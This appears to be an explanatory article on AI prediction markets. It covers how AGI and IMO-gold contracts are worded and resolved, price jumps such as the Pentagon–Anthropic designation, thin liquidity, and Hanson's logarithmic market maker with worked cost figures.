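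A single AGI contract will rarely provide enough evidence for this test. If a sound forecast starts at 50%, its total movement will exceed 2.07 at most 5% of the time, which is the tightest limit Augenblick and Rabin prove. A price would have to move ten points every week for four years to reach that limit. Changes in dates are even harder to judge, because nobody can say what counts as a big change without knowing how widely the possible dates are spread. In the four-contract ladder, a fall of 5 cents in the last two contracts would move the median from the start of 2031 to the start of 2032.

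*Volatility in Prediction Markets* (Xi, Moallemi and colleagues, 2026) offers a rougher yardstick for a single day's move, based on a model of hourly prices on Kalshi. The main part of its formula sets the typical daily move at √(p(1 − p)/d), where p is the price in dollars and d is the number of days left. A contract at 41 cents would typically move by 1.2 cents a day with five years to run, and by 16 cents a day with ten days left. The full model adds a term for trading volume and the gap between the best bid and offer.

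### A real jump: the Pentagon and Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was having the AI company Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with it. Anthropic had insisted that the military not use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that a designation could legally affect only work done under Pentagon contracts.

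Anthropic had no public share price, so Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, looked at two substitutes. Polymarket odds that Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. On Ventuals, where traders bet on the company's value when it goes public, the valuation fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and was back at $550 billion after a day or two.

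The initial fall was probably a response to the announcement. At 90 cents with 307 days left, the formula from Xi and colleagues gives a typical move of 1.7 cents in a day and 3 cents over three days, far less than the 14-cent fall. Prices on two exchanges also fell together. The rebound suggests that traders soon found the threat less serious than it had looked. They had not yet seen the Pentagon's official letter, which *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) dates to 4 March. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the letter's language matched the company's narrow reading.

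The amount of harm traders expected is much harder to estimate. Another market gave a 28% chance that the designation would stick. If that possibility explains the whole net fall of 7 points, traders put the chance of a $500 billion valuation at 90% without the designation and 65% with it, because 0.72 × 90 + 0.28 × 65 = 83. But Alexander thought the dispute was also excellent publicity, and Claude rose to first place in the App Store that weekend. If the publicity added 3 points whether or not the designation stuck, the same 83% price implies 93% without the designation and 57% with it. The US strike on Iran came the day after the announcement and could also have affected both exchanges. Checking whether contracts on OpenAI's valuation fell at the same time would help separate the effects of the two events.

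Very little money was behind the Polymarket price. Polymarket's *Anthropic $500B+ valuation in 2026?* (2026) shows total trading of $26,043 from the contract's opening on 29 January until mid-May. Accrue's *Anthropic $500B+ valuation in 2026?* (2026), a later page from a price tracker, lists one account with 2,000 Yes contracts bought at an average of 81.4 cents, for $1,628 in total. A few people of modest means could have caused both the fall and the recovery. Alexander wrote that the markets had more or less convinced him that the designation would barely harm Anthropic, but his legal arguments support that view better than this contract does.

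The contract was also a crude measure of harm. Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $380 billion that February, so a rise of about a third would be enough for Yes. On 28 May, it announced a funding round at $965 billion. That outcome doesn't show whether 76%, 83% or 90% was the best forecast, since Yes was likely under all three. The round also came before the main court decisions. In August a California judge ruled against the Pentagon (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In a parallel case in September, an appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). None of these prices measured the pace of AI progress, because investors can turn away from one company while the technology advances just as fast.

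### Checking a jump

It helps to check first how much money moved the price. Orrery's *Anthropic's "supply chain risk" designation removed by May 8?* (2026), a tracker page for another Polymarket contract, shows that the price fell 27.5 points in a day on $928 of trading. This was twice the fall in the valuation contract but much less unusual, because with about eight days left the typical daily move was around 17 points. The gap between the best bid and offer was 7 cents, so the last traded price could change by that much just because a seller accepted a bid after a buyer had accepted an offer.

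It also helps to check whether other venues moved, as Ventuals did. Agreement means less if traders on one site copy another, so a simultaneous change among Metaculus forecasters, who don't trade, would be useful extra evidence. Other deadlines on the same ladder are worth checking too. Suppose "before 2028" jumps from 20 to 30 cents while the later contracts don't change. Taken literally, traders have moved 10 points from 2028 and 2029 into 2027 without making AGI by 2030 any likelier. That is possible, but most news of faster progress should raise the later prices as well, and a single trader could easily have moved one contract. The median would still be the start of 2031, so a dashboard with only the median wouldn't show the jump.

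Sometimes a price moves only because the exchange has changed what counts as a yes. If an exchange clarified that a company's own announcement would count as AGI, the price should rise at once, even if traders' expectations about the technology stayed the same. Comparing the time of the jump with the time of any clarification will usually show whether the clarification caused it.

A timeline can also jump because the group of forecasters has changed. Suppose five people give median dates of 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035 and 2040, so the middle one is 2032. If two newcomers join with 2028 and 2029, the middle date becomes 2030, though none of the original five changed their forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* follows named individuals partly for this reason. On a forecasting platform, comparing only people who forecast both before and after the jump avoids this problem.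 Polymarket's public record of trades allows a similar check by account, although one person can trade from several accounts.

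## What the contracts count as AGI or as a milestone

A market price is a forecast of whether a contract's written rules will be met, and those rules may differ greatly from the contract's title. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Yet Yes shares in Polymarket's contract "AI wins IMO gold medal in 2025?" were almost worthless at the end of the year. The rules of the best-known AGI questions differ from their titles in similar ways.

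### Metaculus' two definitions

Metaculus runs two questions on the arrival of general AI. The easier one, about the first "weakly general" system, opened in January 2020. To settle it, a single piece of software must be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind required for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange text with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which
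- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", what is too big?)
- do better than three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984, after less than 100 hours of play

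A single system must pass every test, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* adds that the system must be able to explain how it works.

In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four requirements as met, leaving only the game. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). These results came from three different models, though a newer one could presumably repeat them all. The SAT result is also open to challenge because the rules allow fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more.

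Few people expected an old video game to be the last of the four requirements left unmet. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only one in which somebody tries to make the machine fail. The video game requirement may have gone unmet longest partly because laboratories gain little by running the game. If so, the forecast date depends on when somebody decides to try it, as well as on how good AI is.

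The Metaculus (2023) rules don't require anyone to run the test. A confident and credible statement from the developers that their system could pass is enough. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day somebody first described the system in public, so a vote in 2028 could produce an answer of 2026.

The median forecast on Metaculus was 2050 in early 2020 and January 2026 when The Decoder wrote its headline about human-like AI. In mid-2026 the question was still open, and the median was September 2027, with half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. By Mollick's count, the Atari game was the only requirement AI had not yet met, though a reader of the headline could conclude from the missed date that forecasters had badly overestimated AI.

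The stricter question, on the first "general" AI system, also has four parts. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces most of the rules. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges instructed to expose the machine. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. On a set of exam questions across many subjects, it must average 90%, with at least 75% in each. Finally, it must solve 90% of the problems in the APPS programming benchmark on the first attempt.

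This question was also open in mid-2026, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. Its median was November 2030, down from April 2033 in February. The robot requirement probably explains much of the three-year gap between the two questions, since an AI that could do every office job but couldn't assemble a model car wouldn't meet the stricter question's criteria.

Combining forecasts for these labels can produce odd results. A third question gives a median of 28 months between "weak" AGI and superintelligence. Adding that to the "weak" AGI median of September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for the first "general" AI. Medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people answered the third question, but the most likely explanation is that forecasters don't think a superintelligence must first be able to assemble a model Ferrari, as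 the "general" AI question requires.

Some people think that even the stricter rules are too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves YES if the market's creator thinks the system that settles the Metaculus question isn't general enough to be AGI. It stood at 76%, but odds from only seven traders are weak evidence. The market's existence is more informative, because it shows that at least one forecaster treats "meets the Metaculus rules" and "is AGI" as separate events.

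### When a company says it has AGI

A contract can avoid defining AGI by leaving the definition to a company. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* describes a Polymarket contract that pays Yes if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. The main source is OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. In early June 2026, the contract stood at 12%, with 504 traders and $78,000 traded since it opened.

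On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists, "Welcome to the AGI era." When one of them asked whether this was a formal announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level, spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). He went further in an interview quoted in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026): "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said plainly that AGI had arrived, but his statement doesn't count under these rules.

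A trader holding Yes could argue that a company's president is an official representative and that "we're there" is an announcement. A trader holding No could reply that Brockman spoke for himself and did not accept a direct invitation to make it official. Bauschard (2026) argued for No the next day in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, writing that Brockman had made a historical claim about an era and that OpenAI had not declared that it had built AGI. The No reading is stronger because the rules require an announcement that OpenAI has created AGI, and Brockman did not make one when he easily could have.

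However, ClearMarket, a site that compares contract wording, notes that this contract relies on multiple sources but doesn't say which one prevails if they disagree. Polymarket decides such cases through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome, which stands unless another person challenges it. If there is a dispute, holders of UMA's digital token vote on it. The outcome of the AGI contract could therefore depend on how those voters interpret a remark at a press briefing.

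The price of an announcement contract can also change for reasons unrelated to technology. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to include a clause triggered by the arrival of AGI, but Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced it. Declaring AGI now has fewer legal consequences for OpenAI, which could make an announcement more likely even if its models had stopped improving. Naming a specific model and deadline can make such a question much easier to settle. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and the question resolved No.

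### The Olympiad contracts

The IMO sets six problems over two days, worth a total of 42 points, and a gold medal in 2025 required 35. OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached that score under the same conditions as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a site that marks public predictions as right or wrong, counts "IMO gold medal by 2025" as a hit.

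The Polymarket contract had different rules. According to Struct, which lists the exchange's trades, the contract's two resolution sources were the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a prize funded by the trading firm XTX Markets. The contract would resolve to Yes if either source showed that an AI had won its challenge. The Grand Challenge required developers to make their AI open source before the first day of the contest, which neither laboratory had done. The contract had 929 traders and about $1 million in trading volume, and Yes cost a tenth of a cent in the last recorded trades.

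Kalshi had a similar contract, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, which was priced at 30 cents in April 2025, after $88,000 of trading. Its rules relied on the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets. Manifold users had written several versions of their own, and whether a gold-level score would satisfy each one depended on its wording.

| Contract on the 2025 contest | What counted as Yes | What happened |
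|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | An AI wins one of two outside challenges | Yes ended at 0.1 cents |
| Manifold, gold score | An AI scores gold under contest time limits, reported within a month | The July results fit the written conditions |
| Manifold, named judges | Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI has done it | Resolved on 9 December |
| Manifold, public AI | People outside the laboratory can run the AI themselves | Resolved No on 29 July |

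Prices differed accordingly. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* is the gold-score version. In spring 2025, one trader there pointed out that the money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another replied that the money markets were probably about open-source AI. If everyone had agreed on the facts, and any challenge winner would also have scored gold, the 40-point gap would have been the chance of what then happened, a gold score that neither challenge recognised. Some of the gap may have been disagreement, since different people traded on each site, but it was a mistake to read 30% as the chance that AI would do gold-level mathematics.

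The version with named judges grew out of an argument between Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Christiano's estimate of 8% in February 2022 and Yudkowsky's of more than 16%. Yudkowsky called the open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from judging a claim true even when the ability existed. He restated his forecast to be about the ability alone, but Polymarket's contract kept the open-source condition.

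Even friendly judges had to clarify their rules. Before the contest, traders argued over whether a new model's score on the 2024 problems should count, and one of them bought 10,000 mana of No while they argued. Christiano then wrote in the comments that he would judge only the 2025 contest and only a system built before it. By then, Yes was trading above 80%. Manifold resolved the market three weeks before its deadline, which suggests it resolved Yes, since the rules gave no reason to resolve No early.

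The version about public access resolved the other way. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required only that some people outside the laboratory be able to produce the solutions, but it still resolved No. The gold-score market was the useful one for someone worried about what laboratories can build, while the public-access market was more relevant to a teacher wondering whether students would soon have such a tool.

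Polymarket used the same rules for its 2026 contract, which opened four months after the first gold-level scores. In June 2026, Struct showed Yes at 82 cents on about $6,000 of trading. 24 Канал's *Математичний тріумф машин* (2026) reported that models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, achieved perfect scores in July. The price then fell to 57 cents in late July, according to Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, and by August Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* showed 15% in one place and 22% in another.

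The price fell just as AI solved every problem, so someone looking only at the chart could wrongly conclude that AI had become worse at mathematics. The most likely explanation is that some traders had been betting on the contract's title. When a perfect score didn't trigger a payout, they realized that the named sources had to act first. The page's commentary gives another reason, which is that no AI had formally entered the contest, a competition restricted to school students under 20. The contract's wording is loose enough to allow either reading. However, only about $4,000 changed hands between June and August, so a few sellers could have caused the whole fall.

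The gold-score market on Manifold was better worded. It specified the time limits, banned internet access, allowed proofs in ordinary or formal language and required a report in a reliable publication within a month. Traders still noticed that the rules didn't say whether an AI could submit several attempts and count the best one. A gold medal is also not a fixed standard. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* calls medals "a fickle metric" because the cut-off depends on how the human contestants do, and problems that are hard for them may be easier for an AI.

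Exchanges don't always write rules to fit the event. Solflare's *IMO 2026 Winner?* lists a contract on which country would win the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its rules include the sports broadcasters ESPN and Fox Sports among the sources and ban players and coaches from trading. The prices for five countries add up to 373%, although normally only one can win.

### Which company has the "best" model

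In June 2026, Struct listed a contract on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of the month. It was priced at 89%, and $1.85 million had been traded, nearly 24 times as much as in the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI. Contracts about rank settle quickly because the result can be read from a published leaderboard.

The meaning of "best" also depends on the leaderboard. Orrery's *Will Google have the best AI Agent* names Chatbot Arena as the source for a contract on September 2026. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site ranks models by those votes. A model can do well because its answers are pleasant to read, and a far stronger model that its developer hasn't released won't appear at all. Prices can also move on very little trading. This contract's price fell 7 points in a day on $107 of trades.

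News articles tend to omit these details. OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026* presents such odds as evidence of who leads in AI. Even if that were right, a laboratory's rank doesn't measure how fast AI is improving. If every laboratory's models became twice as good overnight, neither the ranking nor the price would change, so these contracts are nearly useless for an AI timeline, however much money they attract.

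A carefully written question can at least remove doubt about how it resolves. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) covers Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions. It specifies the organisation whose ranking counts, the table on its dashboard, the column to click and the time to read it, about 5 p.m. in New York.

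### Four tests of a workable contract

Under the four tests in the Empiricrafting essay, a contract must be checkable, stable, hard to influence and interesting enough to trade. The economists developed these tests for employment statistics, and AGI contracts pass them less easily.

The contract on OpenAI's announcement does worst. It attracts some attention, but its outcome is easy to check only if the company makes a clear statement. The essay warns against relying on one company's voluntary disclosure, because the company can stop disclosing or change its terms. Brockman's description of AGI as a spiritual concept is a fair example of changed terms. The outcome is also easy to influence, since one executive could make the contract resolve Yes with a single sentence, and anyone who knew about the sentence beforehand could trade on it.

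Metaculus' stricter AGI question attracts plenty of attention but has mixed results on the other criteria. Anyone with the answer key can mark the exam and programming tests, but someone must organise the Turing test, and Metaculus' staff must judge whether it was well designed. The datasets won't change, but laboratories may stop reporting scores on old tests once their models do well on them. Developers could also train a system on the published questions or on the specified model car. They have little reason to do so just to influence a forecast with no money at stake, though the prestige of building the first "general AI" might tempt someone.

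The third case is a contract the economists asked for on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI explores unfamiliar puzzle environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. Suppose the contract paid Yes if any model scored at least 90% by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between steps. Based on this model's scores, the contract would have settled as No or Yes depending on which harness counted, which few traders would have thought to ask about.

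*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, revised five of its metrics after the launch. Good rules would therefore name the harness and specify whether later corrections count. With those additions, this contract would pass the first two tests more clearly than the other two cases do. A trader would struggle to influence the score, although a laboratory could train a model specifically for it.

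It would be harder to keep people interested in a benchmark contract, because benchmarks become less informative as AI scores approach the maximum. For the older ARC-AGI-2, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score before 2027 to be 96.5%, with half of the probability between 94.4% and 98.3%. That question was easy to settle, but by mid-2026 it revealed almost nothing about how fast AI was advancing.

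### What clear rules cost

Questions with clearer rules usually measure something narrower. The question about Humanity's Last Exam leaves hardly any room for dispute because it depends on the top row of a table at 5 p.m. on a Friday, but few people would base their plans on that result. "Will AI match people at most cognitive work?" is much closer to what they want to know, but there is no agreed way to decide when the answer is yes. Surveys have the same problem, and their median dates shift with the definition used.

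The success rate a contract requires can determine how it resolves. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone on tasks for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. A contract on "AI that can do a day's work unaided" would have resolved yes at 50% and no at 80%. Neither standard is wrong, because different uses need different levels of reliability. An employer who checks every result might accept 50%, while a hospital would want more than 80%.

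Contracts that let people decide the outcome can have a broader target, but traders then have to predict how the judges will rule. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required industry experts to agree that it had happened. One user refused to bet because they considered such experts biased, while another bet No because of the Atari game and the single-system rule. The Christiano–Yudkowsky market handled this better. It named its judges, who had publicly disagreed, and one of them answered traders' questions before the event. That arrangement would be harder to trust with millions of dollars at stake, because people would have strong reasons to lobby or bribe a judge.

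A dashboard can recover some of the lost breadth by showing several narrow contracts side by side without averaging them. For the 2025 Olympiad, a single number labelled "AI wins gold" would have hidden the differences between contracts on a gold-level score, a gold-level score from an AI open to the public, and official recognition by an outside challenge. The first outcome happened, the second did not, and the third last traded at about a one-in-a-thousand chance.

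## Thin markets and how to pay for liquidity

A market with clear rules may still attract few traders. Liquidity is the amount people can buy or sell without moving the price much, and traders call a market with little of it "thin". Many AI contracts are so thin that a purchase of less than $100 can change the published probability. Paying people to trade can help, but it may increase trading without improving the forecast.

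### What lies behind a displayed price

The large exchanges keep an order book, which is a list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. The gap between the best bid and the best offer to sell, or ask, is the spread. Depth is the quantity on offer at or near those prices. Suppose the order book for Yes contracts on some AI event looks like this:

| Offers to sell | Offers to buy |
|---|---|
| 50 contracts at 40¢ | 80 contracts at 34¢ |
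| 100 contracts at 45¢ | 100 contracts at 30¢ |
| 200 contracts at 60¢ | 300 contracts at 15¢ |

Polymarket would display the midpoint, 37%. If somebody then buys 150 contracts, she takes everything on sale at 40 and 45 cents and pays $65. The next seller wants 60 cents, so the spread is now 26 cents. That is too wide for the site to use the midpoint, so it shows the last trade instead, and the displayed chance rises to 45%, which looks like news on a chart. The number can also change without a trade. If the buyer offering 34 cents had cancelled before that purchase, the midpoint would have fallen to 35%.

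Nobody in this example needs to believe the chance is 37%. The buyer at 34 cents presumably thinks it is higher than 34%, and the seller at 40 cents thinks it is lower than 40%. Either of them may have placed the order weeks ago and forgotten it. Leaving an order open is risky because anyone who hears news first can accept it before its owner reacts. Ezra Brodey, who ran a small project to subsidise Polymarket contracts in 2023, wrote on the funding site Manifund that users hate leaving orders open, and that this can make trading impossible even when two people are willing to trade with each other.

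The contract on an AI winning gold at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad was about as thin as a listed market can be. On 25 April 2026, a tracker page for the Polymarket contract showed a price of 78 cents, $2,600 of visible orders and $1.82 of trading in the previous 24 hours. By June, according to Struct, visible orders had fallen to $1,596. Since the contract opened, 99 traders had made 384 transactions worth about $6,000, or roughly $16 each. Other AI contracts on the same exchange were much busier:

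| Polymarket contract, June 2026 | Yes price | Total traded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June | 89¢ | $1,850,000 |
| OpenAI has the best model at the end of June | 3¢ | $804,000 |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | 12¢ | $78,000 |
| One particular Claude model is the best on 13 June | 89¢ | $64,700 |
| An AI wins Olympiad gold in 2026 | 82¢ | $6,000 |

The list of individual trades shows how little money was behind the Olympiad contract's price of 82 cents. One account bought about 99 Yes contracts at 70 cents, for $70, and the next day another bought 39 at 81 cents, for $31. Over the following week, a single account took the No side of seven of the eight trades, paying 18 cents a contract and about $13 in total. Most of the people who bought Yes from it at 82 cents spent about $10. A dashboard that reported an 82% chance of AI gold would have been showing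 the price of one person's standing offer.

Total volume is a poor substitute for depth because it counts every trade since the contract opened. It can also be inflated. In *Polymarket-v1 Database*, Qin and Yang (2026) collected 1.2 billion trade records with a face value of $60.9 billion. When they removed records that listed the exchange's own routing addresses as the trader, $28.6 billion remained. Some people also trade with themselves to make a market look busy. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) looked for the most obvious forms of this in 600 Polymarket markets and found that they made up about 1% of trades in the median market and 22% in the worst.

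Dubach also found that the typical spread was 4% of the price, or about 2 cents, for contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, and 18% for contracts below 10 cents. Someone who bought a typical 5-cent contract and immediately sold it would lose about a sixth of her money. Only 33 markets were in the lowest price group, and most of the 600 concerned cryptocurrency or sport, so AI contracts may differ. But contracts on AI disasters tend to be cheap, and a wide relative spread makes correcting their prices less worthwhile.

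A single trade is weak evidence even in a fairly active market. Qin and Yang separated the lasting and temporary effects of trades on price in 6,223 markets with at least 30 trades each. In the median market, about 55% of the movement after a trade was temporary. A dashboard could therefore average prices over a day or a week, though it would then react more slowly to real news. It could also show the bid and the ask next to the midpoint, along with how much money it would take to move the price by five points.

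### Does more trading make a price more accurate?

In theory, deeper markets should be more accurate, because traders can earn more by correcting a mistake in them. However, trading volume is only a rough sign of accuracy. People have little reason to trade if the standing offers are already accurate and their owners adjust them quickly, while a market full of ill-informed gamblers can have enormous volume.

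The best evidence on useful questions comes from Schwarz's analysis in Asterisk, which covers Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026. On both exchanges, among markets that lasted at least 90 days (about a quarter of the sample), those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets, Schwarz found no statistically significant relationship between trading volume and accuracy, whether he used prices from 30 days or 7 days before the end. He suggests that popular short markets may attract less informed traders before experts arrive, or that some high-volume markets consist of a few people betting thousands of dollars each.

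The contract on which company would have the best model at the end of June is therefore less trustworthy than its $1.85 million in trading suggests, at least if it was open for less than 90 days. Volume is more informative for the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI, which runs longer. Its volume of $78,000 is above the recent median of $42,000 for the markets Schwarz considers useful. The Olympiad contract's $6,000 is below that median, which is a reason to trust it less. Contracts on AGI in the 2030s are harder to judge because none has settled, and a pattern among markets lasting a few months may not hold over ten years.

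Schwarz cites Kalshi's COVID-19 series, which averaged about $8,000 of trading per market, as an example of markets too small to be credible. The series had several big misses, including a 3% price on a rise in German cases a week before the Omicron variant hit. Thin trading may have contributed, because an epidemiologist who doubted the price could have earned little by correcting it. But a new variant could have surprised traders in a deep market too, and events priced at 3% should happen about 3% of the time.

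Other studies give more reason to doubt that larger markets are more accurate. In a sample of 1,019 resolved Polymarket markets, Qin and Yang found smaller forecast errors where spreads were wider. They think niche markets with wide spreads attract specialists, while amateurs go elsewhere, but the niche questions may instead have been easier. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* describes a Vanderbilt University study of 2,500 markets in which Polymarket, the largest of three exchanges, was the least accurate and PredictIt, the smallest, was the most accurate, with Kalshi in between. Exchanges list different questions, so this ranking may also reflect how hard the questions were. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices in political markets tend to be too close to 50%, and that large trades on Kalshi were associated with prices even closer to 50%.

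These results are consistent with each other if accuracy depends on a few informed people trading. The Jerusalem Post reports that Gómez-Cram and three co-authors studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and found that about 3% of traders were responsible for most of the movement toward correct prices. Extra money improves a forecast when it gives such people a reason to trade, so a good subsidy has to attract them.

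### Hanson's automated market maker

A market maker always offers to buy and sell, so a trader doesn't have to wait for someone who disagrees. The economist Robin Hanson designed one that consists of a formula and a sponsor's money. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) presents it as a remedy for thin markets. The design works as an ordinary market maker when many people trade and as a scoring rule when only one person does.

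Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) describes the full version. The market always has a current forecast, which anyone may replace. Whoever does so receives the logarithmic score of the new forecast minus that of the old one, multiplied by a dollar amount b that the sponsor chooses. If a trader raises the forecast from 20% to 40% and the event happens, she gains b × ln(0.4/0.2). If it doesn't happen, she loses b × ln(0.8/0.6). As on Metaculus, she does best on average by reporting what she believes.

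The same rule can run as a shop that sells contracts. Let y and n be the numbers of Yes and No contracts sold so far. The software keeps track of a cost function:

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A customer pays the difference between C after her purchase and C before it. The price of the next tiny amount of Yes is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

When y and n are equal, the price is 50 cents, and each Yes sold pushes it up. Buying Yes changes y but leaves n alone. Since 1 − p is e^(n/b) divided by the sum in brackets, C can also be written as n − b × ln(1 − p). The cost of pushing Yes from p to a higher price p′ is therefore

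b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′))

With b = $1,000, moving the price from 20% to 40% costs 1,000 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about $288. The trader gets 981 Yes contracts at an average of 29 cents each. If the event happens, the contracts pay $981, for a profit of $693. If two people make the same move in stages, one from 20% to 30% and the other from 30% to 40%, they pay $134 and $154, which also totals $288.

The sponsor's total bill also depends only on where the forecast starts and ends, however many people trade in between. If it starts at 50% and traders push it all the way to the right answer, the sponsor loses b × ln(1/0.5), or $693 when b is $1,000. No sequence of trades can cost more, which makes the rule attractive to a charity or research group with a fixed budget.

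Choosing b means choosing how much to pay for information. The figures in the table are for a trader who finds the price at 20%, correctly believes the chance is 40%, and moves the price to 40%.

| b | Cost of moving 20% to 40% | Her expected profit | Sponsor's maximum loss from a 50% start |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | $29 | $10 | $69 |
| $1,000 | $288 | $105 | $693 |
| $10,000 | $2,877 | $1,046 | $6,931 |
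| $100,000 | $28,768 | $10,465 | $69,315 |

An expected profit of $105 might pay for an evening of reading, but not for a month investigating how quickly robots are improving. A LessWrong post, *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, therefore argues that b should reflect how important the question is. It also notes that sponsors are hard to find, because a sponsor pays for information that everyone can then read for free, including rivals who declined to contribute.

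A badly chosen starting price wastes money. Suppose everyone knows that an event has about a 5% chance, but the sponsor opens the market at 50% with b = $1,000. The first trader buys No until the price is 5% and makes an expected $495 for information everyone already had. A critic of Brodey's project raised this objection on Manifund, and Brodey agreed that it was strong. Hanson recommends that sponsors start at their own honest estimate. From a 5% start, the expected cost of reaching the right answer is at most $199, though the sponsor can lose $2,996 if the event happens.

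It also takes much less money to raise a low probability than to lower it. With b = $1,000, doubling the forecast of an AI disaster from 1% to 2% costs $10. Somebody who thinks 1% was right must put up $693 to move it back, and will make only $10 if no disaster happens. Few people would bother, so even a well-funded market can show a small risk at twice the probability that informed traders would give it.

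A continuous price can also reflect less thought than it appears to. Hanson's market maker has no spread on tiny trades, so it always displays one exact number, even before the first trade, when that number is only the sponsor's opening guess.

Exchanges tend to give up automated market makers once they have enough customers. Polymarket began with one and later moved to an order book. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that an automated market maker is worth its cost when counterparties are scarce, but that active traders can quote prices to one another without a subsidy. The Olympiad contract used an order book but had too few traders to fill it.

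### Paying people to post offers

On an order book, a sponsor can pay other people to be market makers. Polymarket's *Liquidity rewards* describes how the exchange divides the money. Once a minute, at a random moment, the exchange checks the order book and scores each qualifying order. If the maximum spread is 3 cents, an order 1 cent from the midpoint scores (2/3)², or 4/9, per contract, and an order 2 cents away scores 1/9. Traders who offer both to buy and to sell score higher than those who offer only one, and when the price is below 10 cents or above 90, one-sided offers earn nothing. Each trader then receives a share of the day's reward in proportion to their score.

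A trader suggested using these rewards for AI markets in a 2025 LessWrong post, *Proposal liquid prediction markets for AI forecasting*. Polymarket was then spending about $17,000 a day on rewards across its site, but only $5 a day on the 2025 Olympiad contract. The post proposed spending $30 a day on each of ten AI markets for six months, or about $55,000 in total. Rewards could start at $100 a day for a few days to attract attention. The author expected the most profitable traders to follow, because they don't research markets where they can place only small bets.

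The author also argued that market makers would need little compensation, because the chance of an important AI event next year doesn't usually change much from hour to hour. That is true on most days, but the risk comes from the days when the odds move sharply. The 2026 Olympiad contract fell from 82 cents in June to around 20 in August, and a market maker who had kept buying Yes on the way down would have lost far more than $30 a day. The author, an active Polymarket trader who would profit from extra rewards, acknowledged this conflict of interest and offered not to trade in the sponsored markets.

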